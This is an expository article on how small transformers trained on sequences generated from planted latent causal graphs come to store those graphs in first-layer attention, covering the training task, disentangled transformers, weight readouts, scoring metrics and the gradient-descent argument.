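# Reading latent causal graphs from the attention patterns of transformers trained on structured sequences

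## What is a latent causal graph, and how is it planted in training data?

A latent causal graph describes how a sequence was generated. Its nodes are the positions in the sequence, and an arrow from position 1 to position 3 means that the generating process used the value at position 1 to choose the value at position 3. The graph is latent because the training data contains the sequences without the arrows.

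Researchers use such graphs to study transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models. They pick a graph, generate training sequences from it, train a small transformer to predict tokens (the discrete symbols in a sequence), and look for the graph inside the trained model. In simple settings they find it in attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions. After training, attention points from each token to the token that generated it. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) proved a result of this kind in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, for a task they call "random sequences with causal structure".

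### Parents and roots

The graphs here are directed acyclic graphs, which consist of nodes joined by arrows that never form a cycle. If an arrow runs from j to i, then j is a parent of i. A node without parents is a root. Nichani and colleagues use the positions in a sequence as nodes and allow an arrow from j to i only when j comes before i, which rules out cycles. For most of their paper they also give each position at most one parent, so the graph is a tree or several separate trees. *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies graphs where a position can have several parents.

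An adjacency matrix represents any such graph as a square table with a row for each child and a column for each possible parent. An entry is 1 if an arrow runs from that parent to that child, and 0 otherwise.

*Causal Models* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses an arrow to mark a direct cause, meaning that intervening on the parent can change the child. In *What Is a Causal Graph?*, Dawid (2024) warns against reading this causal meaning into a graph that only records probabilistic dependence. When a graph is planted in training data, though, its arrows at least describe how the program that generates the data works.

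### Markov chains

The arrows show which token depends on which. A transition matrix specifies how, by giving the probability of each value of the child for each value the parent can have.

An alphabet might have two values, sun and rain. Sun is followed by sun with probability 0.9 and by rain with probability 0.1. Rain is followed by sun with probability 0.3 and by rain with probability 0.7. If each day's weather depends only on the day before, through these probabilities, the sequence of days is a Markov chain.

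A stationary distribution is a set of probabilities that one step of the chain leaves unchanged. Here it is 0.75 for sun and 0.25 for rain, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. The textbook chapter *Limit behavior 1* proves that a chain has exactly one stationary distribution if it can get from every value to every other, a property called irreducibility.

Roots have no parent, so their values must be drawn from a distribution of their own. If that is the stationary distribution, every position further down the tree follows it too, and each one shows sun three quarters of the time. The graph can therefore be inferred only from the dependence between positions, not from how often a value appears at a given position.

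### What an attention head computes

A transformer keeps one vector of numbers for each position in the sequence. At the start, the vector encodes the token at that position (the token embedding) and the position itself (the position embedding). Each layer reads the vectors and adds its output to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel between layers.

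Most transformers alternate attention layers, each made of one or more heads, with multilayer perceptrons, which work on each position separately. Only the attention layers carry information from one position to another, so they are the obvious place to look for the graph. If a good prediction at position 5 requires the token at position 3, some head has to carry information about that token to position 5.

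*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, defines the operation with queries, keys and values. It goes like this:

1. At each position, the head multiplies the residual-stream vector by three trained matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value.
2. For position i, the head takes the dot product of i's query with the key at every position j. This gives one score for each j. (The original version also divides the scores by the square root of the key's length.)
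3. A causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so that nothing flows back from the future. "Causal" refers only to time order in this phrase.
4. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total, which leaves weights that sum to one. Scores of 3, 0 and 0 turn into weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045.
5. The output at i is the average of the values under those weights.

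The attention pattern is the square table of weights for all i and j. It has the same shape as the adjacency matrix, which makes it tempting to compare the two.

Training stores the query-key matrix, which combines the query and key matrices into one and stays fixed once training ends. It doesn't store the attention pattern, which the model computes from that matrix and the current input, so a new input will generally produce a new pattern. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that the softmax normalizes scores across positions, so the weight on one position also depends on the scores of all the others.

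How much of the pattern depends on the input? One can answer this exactly for the simplified embeddings that both Nichani and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues analyse. With S possible token values and T positions, each vector is two lists laid end to end: S entries with a single 1 marking the token's value, then T entries with a single 1 marking its position. The query-key matrix has S + T rows and columns, and the score between i and j is the sum of four entries from it:

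- one for the value at i and the value at j,
- one for the value at i and the position j,
- one for the position i and the value at j,
- one for the position i and the position j.

Only the last of these, which is held in the position block of the matrix, does not depend on the tokens. If everything outside that block is zero, the head has the same attention pattern on every input, and anyone can compute it from the weights without running the model. Cheng and colleagues deliberately build their model this way, but in ordinary transformers the pattern is not guaranteed to stay the same across inputs. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2026) accordingly treats an attention matrix as a description of the dependencies in one context rather than as the weights of one fixed graph.

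### The training task

Nichani and colleagues fix the alphabet, the length T and the graph once, before training starts. They then produce each training sequence as follows:

1. Draw a fresh transition matrix at random.
2. Go through positions 1 to T − 1 in order. At a root, draw the token from the stationary distribution. Anywhere else, draw it from the row of the matrix that belongs to the parent's value.
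3. Draw the last token uniformly from the alphabet, whatever came before it.
4. Draw one more token from the row that belongs to the last token's value. This is the target, which the model has to predict.

The main single-parent experiments use an alphabet of 10 values and sequences of 20 positions. Each row of the transition matrix comes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random lists of probabilities, set so that most of a row's probability tends to fall on a few values.

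The transition matrix is new for every sequence, so memorising one is useless, and the model has to estimate it from the sequence it is given. This is in-context learning, which means picking something up from the input with no change to the weights. The graph is the same for every sequence, so the model can learn it during training and store it in its weights. The last token is drawn uniformly, so the model is tested on rare values as often as common ones.

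Nichani and colleagues illustrate the task with five positions plus the uniformly drawn sixth. Position 1 is the parent of 2 and 3, position 2 is the parent of 4, and position 3 is the parent of 5. With the sun-and-rain matrix, one possible run is:

| Position | Parent | Value | Probability of that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | rain | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 (rain) | rain | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1 (rain) | sun | 0.3 |
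| 4 | 2 (rain) | rain | 0.7 |
| 5 | 3 (sun) | sun | 0.9 |
| 6 | none | rain | 0.5 |

The model receives rain, rain, sun, rain, sun, rain. The right prediction is rain with probability 0.7.

Someone who knew the graph but not the matrix would estimate the chance of rain given a rain parent from positions 2, 3 and 4, the ones whose parent is rain. These hold rain, sun and rain, so the estimate is two thirds, which is very close to the true probability. Someone who wrongly assumed that every token depends on the one just before it would use positions 2, 3 and 5 instead. These hold rain, sun and sun, so the estimate would drop to one third.

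Five tokens are too few for a reliable estimate, and this run happens to be a favorable one. A longer sequence would not correct the estimate from the wrong graph, because most of that graph's pairs are only distantly related. They move the estimate towards the stationary distribution, where rain has a probability of one quarter.

With other choices of arrows, the same recipe produces problems that researchers had already studied. If each position's parent is the position just before it, the sequence up to the last token is an ordinary Markov chain, and the model must estimate its transition matrix from a single sample. One circuit that can do this is the induction head, which uses two layers to find earlier occurrences of the current token and predict from what followed them.

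In another graph, every odd position is a root and the parent of the even position after it. The sequence is then a list of input-output pairs, ending with a new input whose output the model has to supply. Nichani and colleagues identify this with earlier experiments on whether transformers can learn a function from examples in the prompt. The graph matches exactly, but the transition matrix fits less well. A function always gives the same output for the same input, so its matrix contains only zeros and ones. The task requires chains that are irreducible and aperiodic, meaning that returns to a value aren't limited to multiples of some period longer than one step. No function on two or more values yields a chain with both properties, so functions are better thought of as a limiting case of the task.

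### Positions or values, fixed or changing

This task involves two graphs. The latent causal graph connects positions. The transition matrix can also be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each value to every value that can follow it. For sun and rain, this gives two nodes with arrows both ways and a loop on each. This second graph is full of cycles and contains no positions, and the full task uses a new one for every sequence. A claim that a transformer "learned the graph" could refer to either graph, and each would require different evidence. Because a position block ignores values, it can hold a graph over positions but not one over values.

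Nodes can also be variables at particular time steps, rather than positions in a line of symbols. Wang and colleagues work with time series of several variables, where a candidate parent is a variable at a certain lag, such as temperature two steps ago, and the same arrows apply at every time step.

It also matters whether the graph stays the same throughout training. In the task above it does, so one set of weights can contain it. If every context had its own graph, the weights could contain at most a procedure for inferring it, and finding a particular graph would require looking at the attention pattern on that context. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026) studies this second case by probing TabPFN, a transformer pretrained to make predictions from tables of data, on 300 synthetic causal models with known graphs. The weights are the same for all 300, so differences between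 the graphs can show up only in what the model computes on each dataset.

### Scoring a guessed graph

Researchers plant a graph in training data because nobody knows the true graph behind ordinary text. If an attention head links verbs to their subjects, for example, researchers can't check that link against the true graph. A readout is any fixed procedure that turns weights or activations into a guessed graph. When the graph is planted, researchers can count the readout's errors arrow by arrow. They can also change one thing at a time, such as adding parents or noise, and see where the readout fails. But planted data are much tidier than text, so a readout that works on them may still fail on text.

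The simplest score is the attention weight a head puts on each position's true parent, averaged over the positions that have one. A perfect head gets 1. The baseline is above 0, because a head that spread its weight evenly would get about 0.14 on random graphs with twenty positions, like those Nichani and colleagues use for this score.

F1 scores the readout's final list of guessed arrows. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of guessed arrows that are real) and recall (the share of real arrows that were guessed). The five-position graph has four arrows, so a guess of five arrows with three correct has precision 0.6, recall 0.75 and an F1 of 0.67. The score depends on the rule for choosing which arrows to keep. Wang and colleagues compare keeping the k strongest candidates for each target with keeping every candidate that gets more than an even share. The even-share rule tends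 to give lower F1 as the context grows, but choosing k well requires some idea of how many parents to expect.

AUROC does not require a cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true arrow scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* computes AUROC using attention averaged over heads as the score. When true arrows are rare, the recovered graph can be poor even if AUROC is high. For example, a chain of twenty positions has 19 true arrows among 190 candidates, and at an AUROC of 0.9, a true arrow ranks below about 17 false ones on average.

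## Where does the graph end up in a trained transformer, and can it be read off the weights?

When Nichani and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on the single-parent task, the graph ended up in the position block of the first layer's query-key matrix. In their simplest models, anyone can read it from those weights without running the model. The second layer uses what the first layer gathered to estimate the transition probabilities, and contains no graph itself.

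### Disentangled transformers

Those simplest models are disentangled transformers, which Friedman, Wettig and Chen proposed in 2023. The layers of an ordinary transformer add their outputs to the residual stream, which makes it hard to tell where each part of a vector came from. A disentangled transformer appends each output instead, so the vector gets longer with every layer and everything already in it keeps its own coordinates.

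With 10 token values and 20 positions, each vector starts with 30 numbers. The first-layer head produces a weighted average of these vectors, and appending that average gives 60 numbers. The second layer doubles this to 120.

The design also omits multilayer perceptrons, uses one matrix per head in place of separate query and key matrices, and uses the final output matrix in place of value matrices, as described in *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025). A two-layer model with one head per layer therefore has only three trained matrices: a 30-by-30 query-key matrix, a 60-by-60 query-key matrix, and a 10-by-120 output matrix.

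### The two-layer circuit

Nichani and colleagues give explicit values for these three matrices that solve the task.

In the first layer, every entry outside the position block is zero. Inside the block, the entry for position i and candidate j is a large number β₁ if j is the parent of i, and zero otherwise, so the block is the adjacency matrix multiplied by β₁.

A position with a parent then gives that parent a score of β₁, and gives itself and every other earlier position a score of zero. If β₁ is large enough, the softmax puts nearly all the weight on the parent. The β₁ needed grows with the number of positions being scored. With β₁ = 3, position 5 puts a weight of 0.83 on its parent, but position 20 puts only 0.51 on its parent, because the nineteen other positions each receive a small share. With β₁ = 8, the weight position 20 puts on its parent rises to 0.99.

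The head's output at position i is now nearly a copy of the parent's vector, and the model appends it to the vector at position i. Position i then holds its own value and position, followed by its parent's.

A root's row of the block contains only zeros. The softmax turns equal scores into equal weights, so a root attends evenly to itself and every position before it, and stores an average over those positions.

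The second layer's matrix also has a single nonzero block, which compares the value at one position with the stored parent value at another. The block is the identity matrix multiplied by a second large number, β₂, so two values score β₂ if they are the same and zero if they differ. The last token therefore spreads its attention evenly over all the positions whose parent value matches its own, and the head averages the vectors at those positions. The first ten numbers of the average are the fractions of those positions that hold each of the ten token values. The output matrix passes on these ten numbers and drops the rest.

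If the last token has value s, the predicted probability of s′ is

(number of arrows with parent value s and child value s′) ÷ (number of arrows with parent value s).

This is the empirical transition probability, which is what a person who knew the graph would get by counting.

### A forward pass with numbers

Take the five-position graph again, with the sequence rain, rain, sun, rain, sun, rain. Suppose that β₁ is so large that the first layer copies perfectly, and that β₂ is 10. The last token is rain, so it scores each position by how much rain that position has stored:

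| Position | Own value | Parent | Stored by layer one | Score from the last token | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain | none | rain | 10 | 0.248 |
| 2 | rain | 1 | rain | 10 | 0.248 |
| 3 | sun | 1 | rain | 10 | 0.248 |
| 4 | rain | 2 | rain | 10 | 0.248 |
| 5 | sun | 3 | sun | 0 | 0.000 |
| 6 | rain | none | two thirds rain | 6.7 | 0.009 |

Adding up the weights on the positions that hold rain gives a prediction of 0.75. The true probability is 0.7, and counting arrows gives two thirds.

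So the circuit only approximately counts arrows, because position 1 is a root that can attend only to itself and therefore stores its own value as if it were its parent's. That value happens to be rain, so it counts as a match for the last token. Position 6 is also a root, but it stores an average, which scores lower than a full match and gets almost no weight. In a footnote to a related construction, Nichani and colleagues note that roots at the beginning of a sequence can cause this error, and that they make up a vanishing fraction of the tokens in typical sequences. This sequence is so short that one such root supplies a quarter of the estimate.

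The circuit needs both layers. Before the first layer runs, position 3 holds the value sun but no information about the rain that produced it, so the last token has nothing to match against.

### On a chain, the circuit is an induction head

If every position's parent is the position just before it, the first layer attends one step back from every position. Interpretability researchers call a head that does this a previous-token head. *What Survives the Reset* (2026), a paper on induction circuits, uses the sequence "a b c a b" to show how a second-layer head builds on this. The previous-token head writes "preceded by b" into the vector at c. At the final b, the second-layer head attends to the position with that mark, which is c, and copies c to the output. The paper also notes that the first step requires an attention pattern that depends only on position, and that no part of the circuit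 depends on what the tokens mean.

This is the induction head described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on how transformers work. When earlier instances of the current token had different continuations, the circuit of Nichani and colleagues averages them. If A was followed once by B and once by C, the circuit gives each a probability of one half. This version is usually called a statistical induction head. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports one in a trained transformer, where the first attention layer selects the previous state and the second selects positions that follow the current state.

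In this circuit, only the position block of the first layer depends on the chain. Replacing that block turns an induction head into a solver for any other single-parent graph, with the second layer and the output matrix unchanged.

### What training produced

Nichani and colleagues started every entry of the three matrices at zero, left them all free to change, and ran gradient descent for 131,072 steps. The model learned the circuit above. The position block of the first layer converged to the adjacency matrix, up to scale. The second-layer block that compares values and the output-matrix block that passes on the averaged values both converged to the identity. These three blocks hold 600 of the model's 5,700 entries, and the rest stayed small.

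The pattern was the same for a chain, for a list of input-output pairs, and for a random graph.

It matters that the entries were free, because other studies fix the graph's location in advance. Cheng and colleagues set everything outside the position block to zero, and *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) analyses a first layer whose attention relies only on one-hot position embeddings. In such models, the graph can't appear anywhere else. The models of Nichani and colleagues could have used thousands of other entries but barely did, because the gradient on the first layer is strongest at the true parent.

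To measure how well the block matches the graph, they trained models on 20 random graphs, each with 20 positions and three token values. Each position was a root with probability one half, and otherwise its parent was chosen uniformly from the earlier positions. On average, the trained models put a weight of 0.837 on the true parent, with a standard deviation of 0.054 across the graphs, compared with about 0.14 if the weight were spread evenly. They computed the 0.837 from the models' weights alone by masking the position block, applying the softmax to each row, and looking up the entry for the true parent.

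We cannot tell from an average of 0.837 how many arrows a reader of the weights would get right. A parent with more than half the weight in its row must be the largest entry, but if it has less than half, another position may have more. At this average, just under a third of the arrows could be wrong if the parent got almost half the weight in the wrong rows and all of it in the right ones. No arrows would be wrong if the parent's weight were close to 0.837 in every row. Nichani and colleagues report no count of errors, but they show that the average weight is large at every position in the sequence, so the readout does not fail towards the end, where there are more candidates to choose from.

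Reading trained weights block by block has worked on at least one very different problem. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) describes a disentangled transformer that learned to invert permutations once the causal mask was removed. Its output matrix was close to zero except for one block, which was the identity, and the paper presents the learned weights as a constructive proof that a solution exists.

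### A readout, step by step

For a disentangled model, the position block is already there to be cut out. In a standard transformer it takes one multiplication to get it, because the position embeddings are vectors of ordinary numbers that share their coordinates with the token embeddings. The whole procedure is:

1. Take the query-key matrix W of the first-layer head. It has one row and one column for each dimension of the residual stream.
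2. Multiply it by the position embeddings on both sides. If P is the matrix with one column per position, the product is PᵀWP. It has a row and a column for each position, and its entries are the scores that positions would give one another if tokens had no values.
3. Mask every entry that would let a position attend to a later one.
4. Apply the softmax to each row.
5. In each row, take the position with the largest entry as the parent.
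6. If a row is close to uniform, call that position a root instead.

Here is the procedure from step 3 on, with invented scores for the six-token example:

| Position | Scores after masking | Weights after softmax | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | root |
| 2 | 4.0, 0.0 | 0.98, 0.02 | parent is 1 |
| 3 | 4.0, 0.2, 0.0 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | parent is 1 |
| 4 | 0.1, 4.0, 0.3, 0.0 | 0.02, 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 | parent is 2 |
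| 5 | 0.0, 0.2, 4.0, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.93, 0.02, 0.02 | parent is 3 |
| 6 | 0.1, 0.0, 0.2, 0.0, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.17, 0.16, 0.19, 0.16, 0.17, 0.16 | root |

Comparing raw scores across rows without applying the softmax would be a mistake, because adding the same number to every score in a row leaves the attention unchanged. For example, a row of 7, 7 and 7 produces the same uniform attention as a row of zeros.

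The test for roots needs a threshold that depends on the position, because a largest weight of 0.5 is uniform at position 2 but ten times the uniform share at position 20. Position 1 is always a root, even though its largest weight is always 1. A position can attend to itself but can't be its own parent, so the test also needs a rule for rows that peak on the diagonal. The simplest rule is to treat those positions as having no parent.

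The readout also leaves out the three parts of each score that involve token values, although they are just as easy to compute from the embeddings and W. These parts are small in the disentangled models of Nichani and colleagues. Where they are large, the table does not match how the head attends when the model runs.

### Why the multiplication works

Step 2 relies on a proof by Nichani and colleagues that for every attention-only transformer, there is a disentangled transformer with the same number of layers and heads that gives the same output on every input.

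The proof uses a matrix Z whose columns are the token embeddings and the position embeddings P. At the input, the standard model's vector at each position is the sum of one token column and one position column. This sum equals Z times the disentangled vector, which has a single 1 for the value and a single 1 for the position. W therefore gives two standard vectors the same score that ZᵀWZ gives the two corresponding disentangled vectors, so the attention patterns are equal. ZᵀWZ has four blocks, and the block that compares positions with positions is PᵀWP.

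For later layers, the proof adds columns to Z. A head in the standard model averages vectors and multiplies the result by its value matrix V. The disentangled model instead appends the average of its own vectors, without multiplying by V, and Z gains the columns VZ. Multiplying the longer disentangled vector by the longer Z again gives the standard vector. The same step works for every layer, and the disentangled model's output matrix is the product of the standard output matrix and the final Z.

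The theorem also holds in the other direction. A standard transformer can implement any disentangled one if its residual stream is wide enough for each head to write to its own unused coordinates. The two-layer model above requires a width of 120.

This lets researchers prove results about disentangled models without excluding any function that an attention-only transformer can compute, and *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* cites the theorem for that purpose. It also means the position block of a standard model's first layer is well defined, and anyone with the weights can compute it exactly.

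The theorem does not guarantee that the block will contain the graph, because it compares only what the two kinds of model can compute and does not cover training. Gradient descent on separate query and key matrices, with overlapping embeddings, could take a different path from gradient descent on one merged matrix with separate coordinates. The theorem also covers only attention layers, so it does not apply to models with multilayer perceptrons or with layer normalization, which rescales each vector before it enters a layer.

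The translation also has a practical limit, because the disentangled vector grows by a factor of one plus the number of heads at each layer. Starting from 30 numbers, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads would end up with vectors of about 700 trillion numbers. The translation is a single matrix product for the first layer of a small model, but it is too large to write out for the last layer of a large one.

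### Standard transformers

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a standard two-layer attention-only transformer, with one head per layer, on lists of eight item-label pairs followed by a query item whose label the model had to supply. They then multiplied the first layer's query and key matrices by the position embeddings on both sides. The entries just below the diagonal dominated the result, which means that each position attends to the one before it. The rest of the circuit was also visible in the weights, with a single block standing out in each of the other matrices. They attributed some noise in the weights to random initialization and stochastic gradient descent.

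This is good evidence that the weight readout does not depend on the disentangled architecture. It also shows that a readout can describe a head correctly without matching the causal graph of the data. In the item-label task, only labels have a parent, which is the item just before them. But Muşat and colleagues placed each 17-token sequence at a random point among 32 positions, so any position after the first could hold a label, and the head learned to attend one step back from all of them. Read as a graph, this pattern is a chain of 31 arrows, while any single sequence has only eight real ones. The arrows from each label to the next item do not reflect how the pairs were made.

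Nichani and colleagues also tried a standard model, departing further from the theory by adding a multilayer perceptron between the attention layers. This time they looked at activations, averaging the trained model's first-layer attention patterns over 1,024 sequences. With 10 token values, 20 positions and 30-dimensional embeddings, the average was approximately the adjacency matrix.

That is weaker evidence for a graph in the weights than PᵀWP would be. An average can hide variation between inputs. For example, a head that attends fully to position 3 on half of the sequences and fully to position 4 on the other half has the same average as one that always splits its attention evenly between the two. We also can't tell from the average which part of the query-key matrix produced the pattern.

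In this experiment's random graph, the roots (positions without a parent) seemed to attend to the first token instead of spreading their attention evenly. Step 6 of the readout would miss them, and step 5 would give each one a false arrow from position 1. If half the positions are roots, as in the 20 random graphs, there would be about as many false arrows as true ones, so precision would drop to around one half even if the readout identified every true parent. Deleting all arrows from position 1 could remove true ones, since position 1 may be a real parent.

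*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) compares a hand-built circuit, a trained disentangled transformer and a trained standard transformer on the same task, and reports that all three implement the same two-stage circuit. It shows that the disentangled model's learned weights recover the structure of the hand-built ones, but it compares all three models through their attention patterns. D'Angelo and colleagues also found matching attention patterns in constructed and trained models.

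Attention scores computed from position embeddings alone can make a head's pattern look much cleaner than it is in normal use. The blog post *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* gives an example from a small attention-only language model. With position embeddings alone, a previous-token head put all of its attention on the previous token. With token embeddings alone, it put all of its attention on the marker that opens the sequence. With both, as in normal use, it split most of its attention between those two places and gave about 0.07 each to the current token and the token two steps back.

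Adding the two sets of scores wouldn't produce the combined pattern. On random tokens, the token-only scores were about the same everywhere except at the opening marker, and adding a constant to the position-only scores wouldn't flatten their peak. Layer normalization is a likely reason for the difference, since it rescales the vector after the token embedding is added, which shrinks the share that comes from position. In the position-only pattern, the largest entry would still have identified the right token. A second head in the same model was less sharply peaked even in its position-only pattern, with about 0.59 on the token two steps back, 0.28 on the previous one and 0.10 on the one three steps back. Those numbers would be hard to interpret if a token had several parents.

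There is some evidence that position and content can be separated in larger models. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) examined pretrained transformers and found that the query-key matrices of most heads look like the sum of a low-rank part that governs the effects of position, a diagonal part that strengthens or weakens the effects of tokens, and noise. The paper calls this decomposition heuristic. These models also learned from ordinary text, so there is no planted graph to check the positional part against.

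### What the experimenters made easy

The models had enough embedding dimensions to keep different kinds of information separate. One-hot embeddings do not overlap, so a change to the position block can't disturb the other three. Muşat and colleagues used 2,048 dimensions for 32 token values and 32 positions, and random vectors in a space that large are nearly orthogonal. They remark that this is why a disentangled stream is equivalent to a very wide ordinary one.

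The standard model of Nichani and colleagues uses 30 fixed random embeddings in 30 dimensions. These vectors overlap, but they are almost certain to be linearly independent, in which case some query-key matrix produces any chosen position block and zeros in the other three blocks. Such a matrix is not guaranteed to exist when there are more tokens and positions than dimensions, as is normal in a language model.

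Small head size is another constraint, which these experiments mostly avoided. If a head's queries and keys have k dimensions, its position block has rank at most k, while the adjacency matrix of a 20-position chain has rank 19. A head with 8 dimensions can't store that matrix exactly, but it may not need to, because the readout only requires the parent's entry to be the largest in its row. In principle, even two dimensions are enough if the keys lie on a circle and each query points at its parent's key. The block would then look nothing like an adjacency matrix before the softmax, and the scores would have to be large to keep the attention weight from spreading to neighbouring positions.

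The models also had a separate embedding for every absolute position. Many transformers use relative positions instead, including the disentangled transformer in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026). Part of each attention score in that model comes from a table indexed by the distance between two positions. In the first layer, where the vectors contain only token values, such a table can express "attend one step back" or "attend two steps back", but it can't represent the five-position graph, in which position 2's parent is one step back and position 3's is two steps back. A readout for these models recovers distances, and works only for graphs that repeat the same distances throughout.

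Finally, the graph's location was known in advance. With one parent per token and one head in the first layer, a single matrix has to hold the whole graph. Tokens with several parents need several heads, about one per parent, and the readout has to combine them to recover the graph. Two layers are also the fewest that can solve the task, so the copying has to happen in the first. A model with more layers than it needs can do the copying elsewhere, and the first-layer readout may not recover the graph.

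## Why does gradient descent make attention point at parents?

The training loss depends only on how well the model predicts the token that follows the sequence, not on whether it recovers the graph. Nichani and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, training on this loss is enough to make the first layer's attention point at parents. The entry for i and j in the position block grows faster the more the prediction would gain from copying the token at position j to position i. Copying the parent's token helps most, so the parent's entry grows fastest and the parent ends up with nearly all of the attention.

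### The simplified model

The proof keeps only the three weight blocks that grew large in the trained disentangled transformers. It fixes the output block at the identity, so gradient descent trains only the first layer's position block and the second-layer block that compares values.

The position block starts at zero, so every position attends evenly to itself and all earlier positions. The value block starts at the identity times a tiny positive number β₂, so the last token barely distinguishes between positions.

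Gradient descent then runs in two stages, changing only the position block in the first and only the value block in the second. Each step uses the population loss, which is the exact average over every transition matrix and sequence the task can produce. A real training run would use a batch of samples instead. The loss adds a small constant to every predicted probability because the model gives probability zero to any value missing from the sequence, which could otherwise make the loss infinite.

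### What the gradient measures

Because β₂ is tiny, the last token attends almost evenly to the whole sequence, with slightly more weight on positions that have stored the last token's value. The model therefore assigns each value a probability close to its frequency in the sequence.

Suppose position i now moves some of its first-layer attention to position j. This matters when the token at j has the same value as the last token. Call that value s, and call the value at position i s′. Position i gets slightly more weight from the last token, so the model gives s′ a slightly higher probability. Whether this helps depends on the ratio

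π(s′ | s) ÷ μ(s′).

The numerator is the true probability that s′ follows s. The denominator is the stationary probability of s′, which is about what the model predicts at this point. If the ratio is above 1, the model underestimates s′, and the change moves the prediction in the right direction.

Averaging the ratio over all transition matrices, and over the tokens that occur at j and i, gives a score for the pair:

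g(i, j) = average of π(s′ | s) ÷ μ(s′), minus 1.

The sun-and-rain matrix shows how the score behaves. The ratios are the same whatever j is, but the pairs of values occur with different probabilities:

| Value at j | Value at i | Ratio | Probability if j is the parent | If j is the grandparent | If j is unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sun | sun | 1.2 | 0.675 | 0.630 | 0.5625 |
| sun | rain | 0.4 | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.1875 |
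| rain | sun | 0.4 | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.1875 |
| rain | rain | 2.8 | 0.175 | 0.130 | 0.0625 |
| **Score** | | | **0.36** | **0.216** | **0** |

The parent scores highest because parent and child most often form the pairs that the transition matrix favors. For an unrelated position, the contributions from favored and unfavored pairs cancel exactly.

The gradient isn't quite the score itself, because attention weights have to sum to one. If a(i, j) is the current attention weight from i to j, one step of gradient descent pushes the entry for i and j by an amount proportional to

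(β₂ ÷ ST) × a(i, j) × (g(i, j) − the average score of row i under its current attention),

where S is the number of values and T the sequence length. There is also an error term, which shrinks as the sequence contains more independent samples. An entry grows if its score is above the row's average and shrinks if it is below.

### Why the parent scores highest

If j is the parent of i, then the pair (s, s′) occurs with probability μ(s)π(s′ | s), and for a single matrix the score becomes

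sum over s and s′ of μ(s) π(s′ | s)² ÷ μ(s′), minus 1.

This is the chi-squared mutual information between the two tokens. It measures dependence by squaring the probability of each pair of values, dividing by the probability the pair would have if the tokens were independent, summing over all pairs, and subtracting 1. The result is zero if the tokens are independent and positive otherwise.

For any other j, the score is not a mutual information. It combines the transition probabilities of neighbors in the graph with the pair probabilities of two tokens that may be far apart. But a short argument bounds it. For any two numbers, the product is at most half the sum of the squares, and applying this term by term gives

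g(i, j) ≤ ½ × (information between i and its parent) + ½ × (information between i and j).

The second half follows from the data processing inequality. Any other earlier position j is connected to i only through i's parent, if it is connected at all, so j can't share more information with i than the parent does. When every transition has a positive probability, each step along the graph loses some information, so j shares strictly less. The score of j is therefore lower than the parent's. For the grandparent in the weather example, the bound is 0.245 and the score is 0.216, both well under the parent's 0.36.

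This argument does not rule out a position attending to itself, because nothing is more informative about a token than the token itself. The score for a position attending to itself is the sum of all the repeat probabilities π(s | s), minus 1. The proof needs a separate assumption to keep this score at zero, and the two-state example below shows what happens without it.

### From scores to attention

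At the start of training, the parent has the highest score in its row, so it is above the average and its entry grows. Other candidates' entries may also grow for a while, but as attention moves to the parent, the row's average rises above their scores and towards the parent's. Once the parent has nearly all the weight, the average almost equals its score and the growth stops. The number of steps in the first stage is on the order of T² log T divided by the product of β₂ and the learning rate.

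Roots behave differently because they have no connection to any earlier position. Every score in a root's row is zero, so its attention stays close to uniform. This holds only approximately, since the error term can still change the entries. Nichani and colleagues bound this change, but their bound is too loose to be informative for roots near the beginning of the sequence.

The first stage works like the Chow-Liu algorithm, published in 1968, which fits a tree to data by computing the mutual information between every pair of variables and keeping the links with the largest total. If we know the order of the variables, we can link each one separately to the earlier variable with which it shares the most information, or to none if it shares no information with any of them. Gradient descent produces the same links because the same position has the highest score.

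The mutual information has to be computed within each transition matrix, because pooling the sequences from all matrices first could hide the dependence between parent and child completely. For example, if children usually copy their parents under half the matrices and usually differ from them under the other half, parent and child look independent in the pooled data. Gradient descent avoids this problem because the target token comes from the same matrix as the sequence, so the loss always compares each sequence with its own transition probabilities.

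### The theorem

The main theorem applies to the single-parent task. It uses one positive number γ throughout and makes these assumptions:

- In every matrix, each transition probability is greater than γ/S.
- In every matrix, the child depends on the parent by at least a minimum amount: the squared distances between the rows and the stationary distribution add up to at least γ²/S.
- The distribution of matrices is symmetric, so relabeling the values doesn't change it.
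- The average of all the matrices has 1/S in every entry. This is the constant-mean assumption.
- At least a share γ of the positions have a parent.
- The effective sequence length is at least some polynomial in 1/γ and S.

The effective sequence length, a rough count of independent samples, is T divided by the largest number of leaves on any tree in the graph, where a leaf is a position without children. A chain has one leaf, so its effective length is T. The five-position graph from earlier has six positions with the final token included, and no tree in it has more than two leaves, so its effective length is 6/2 = 3.

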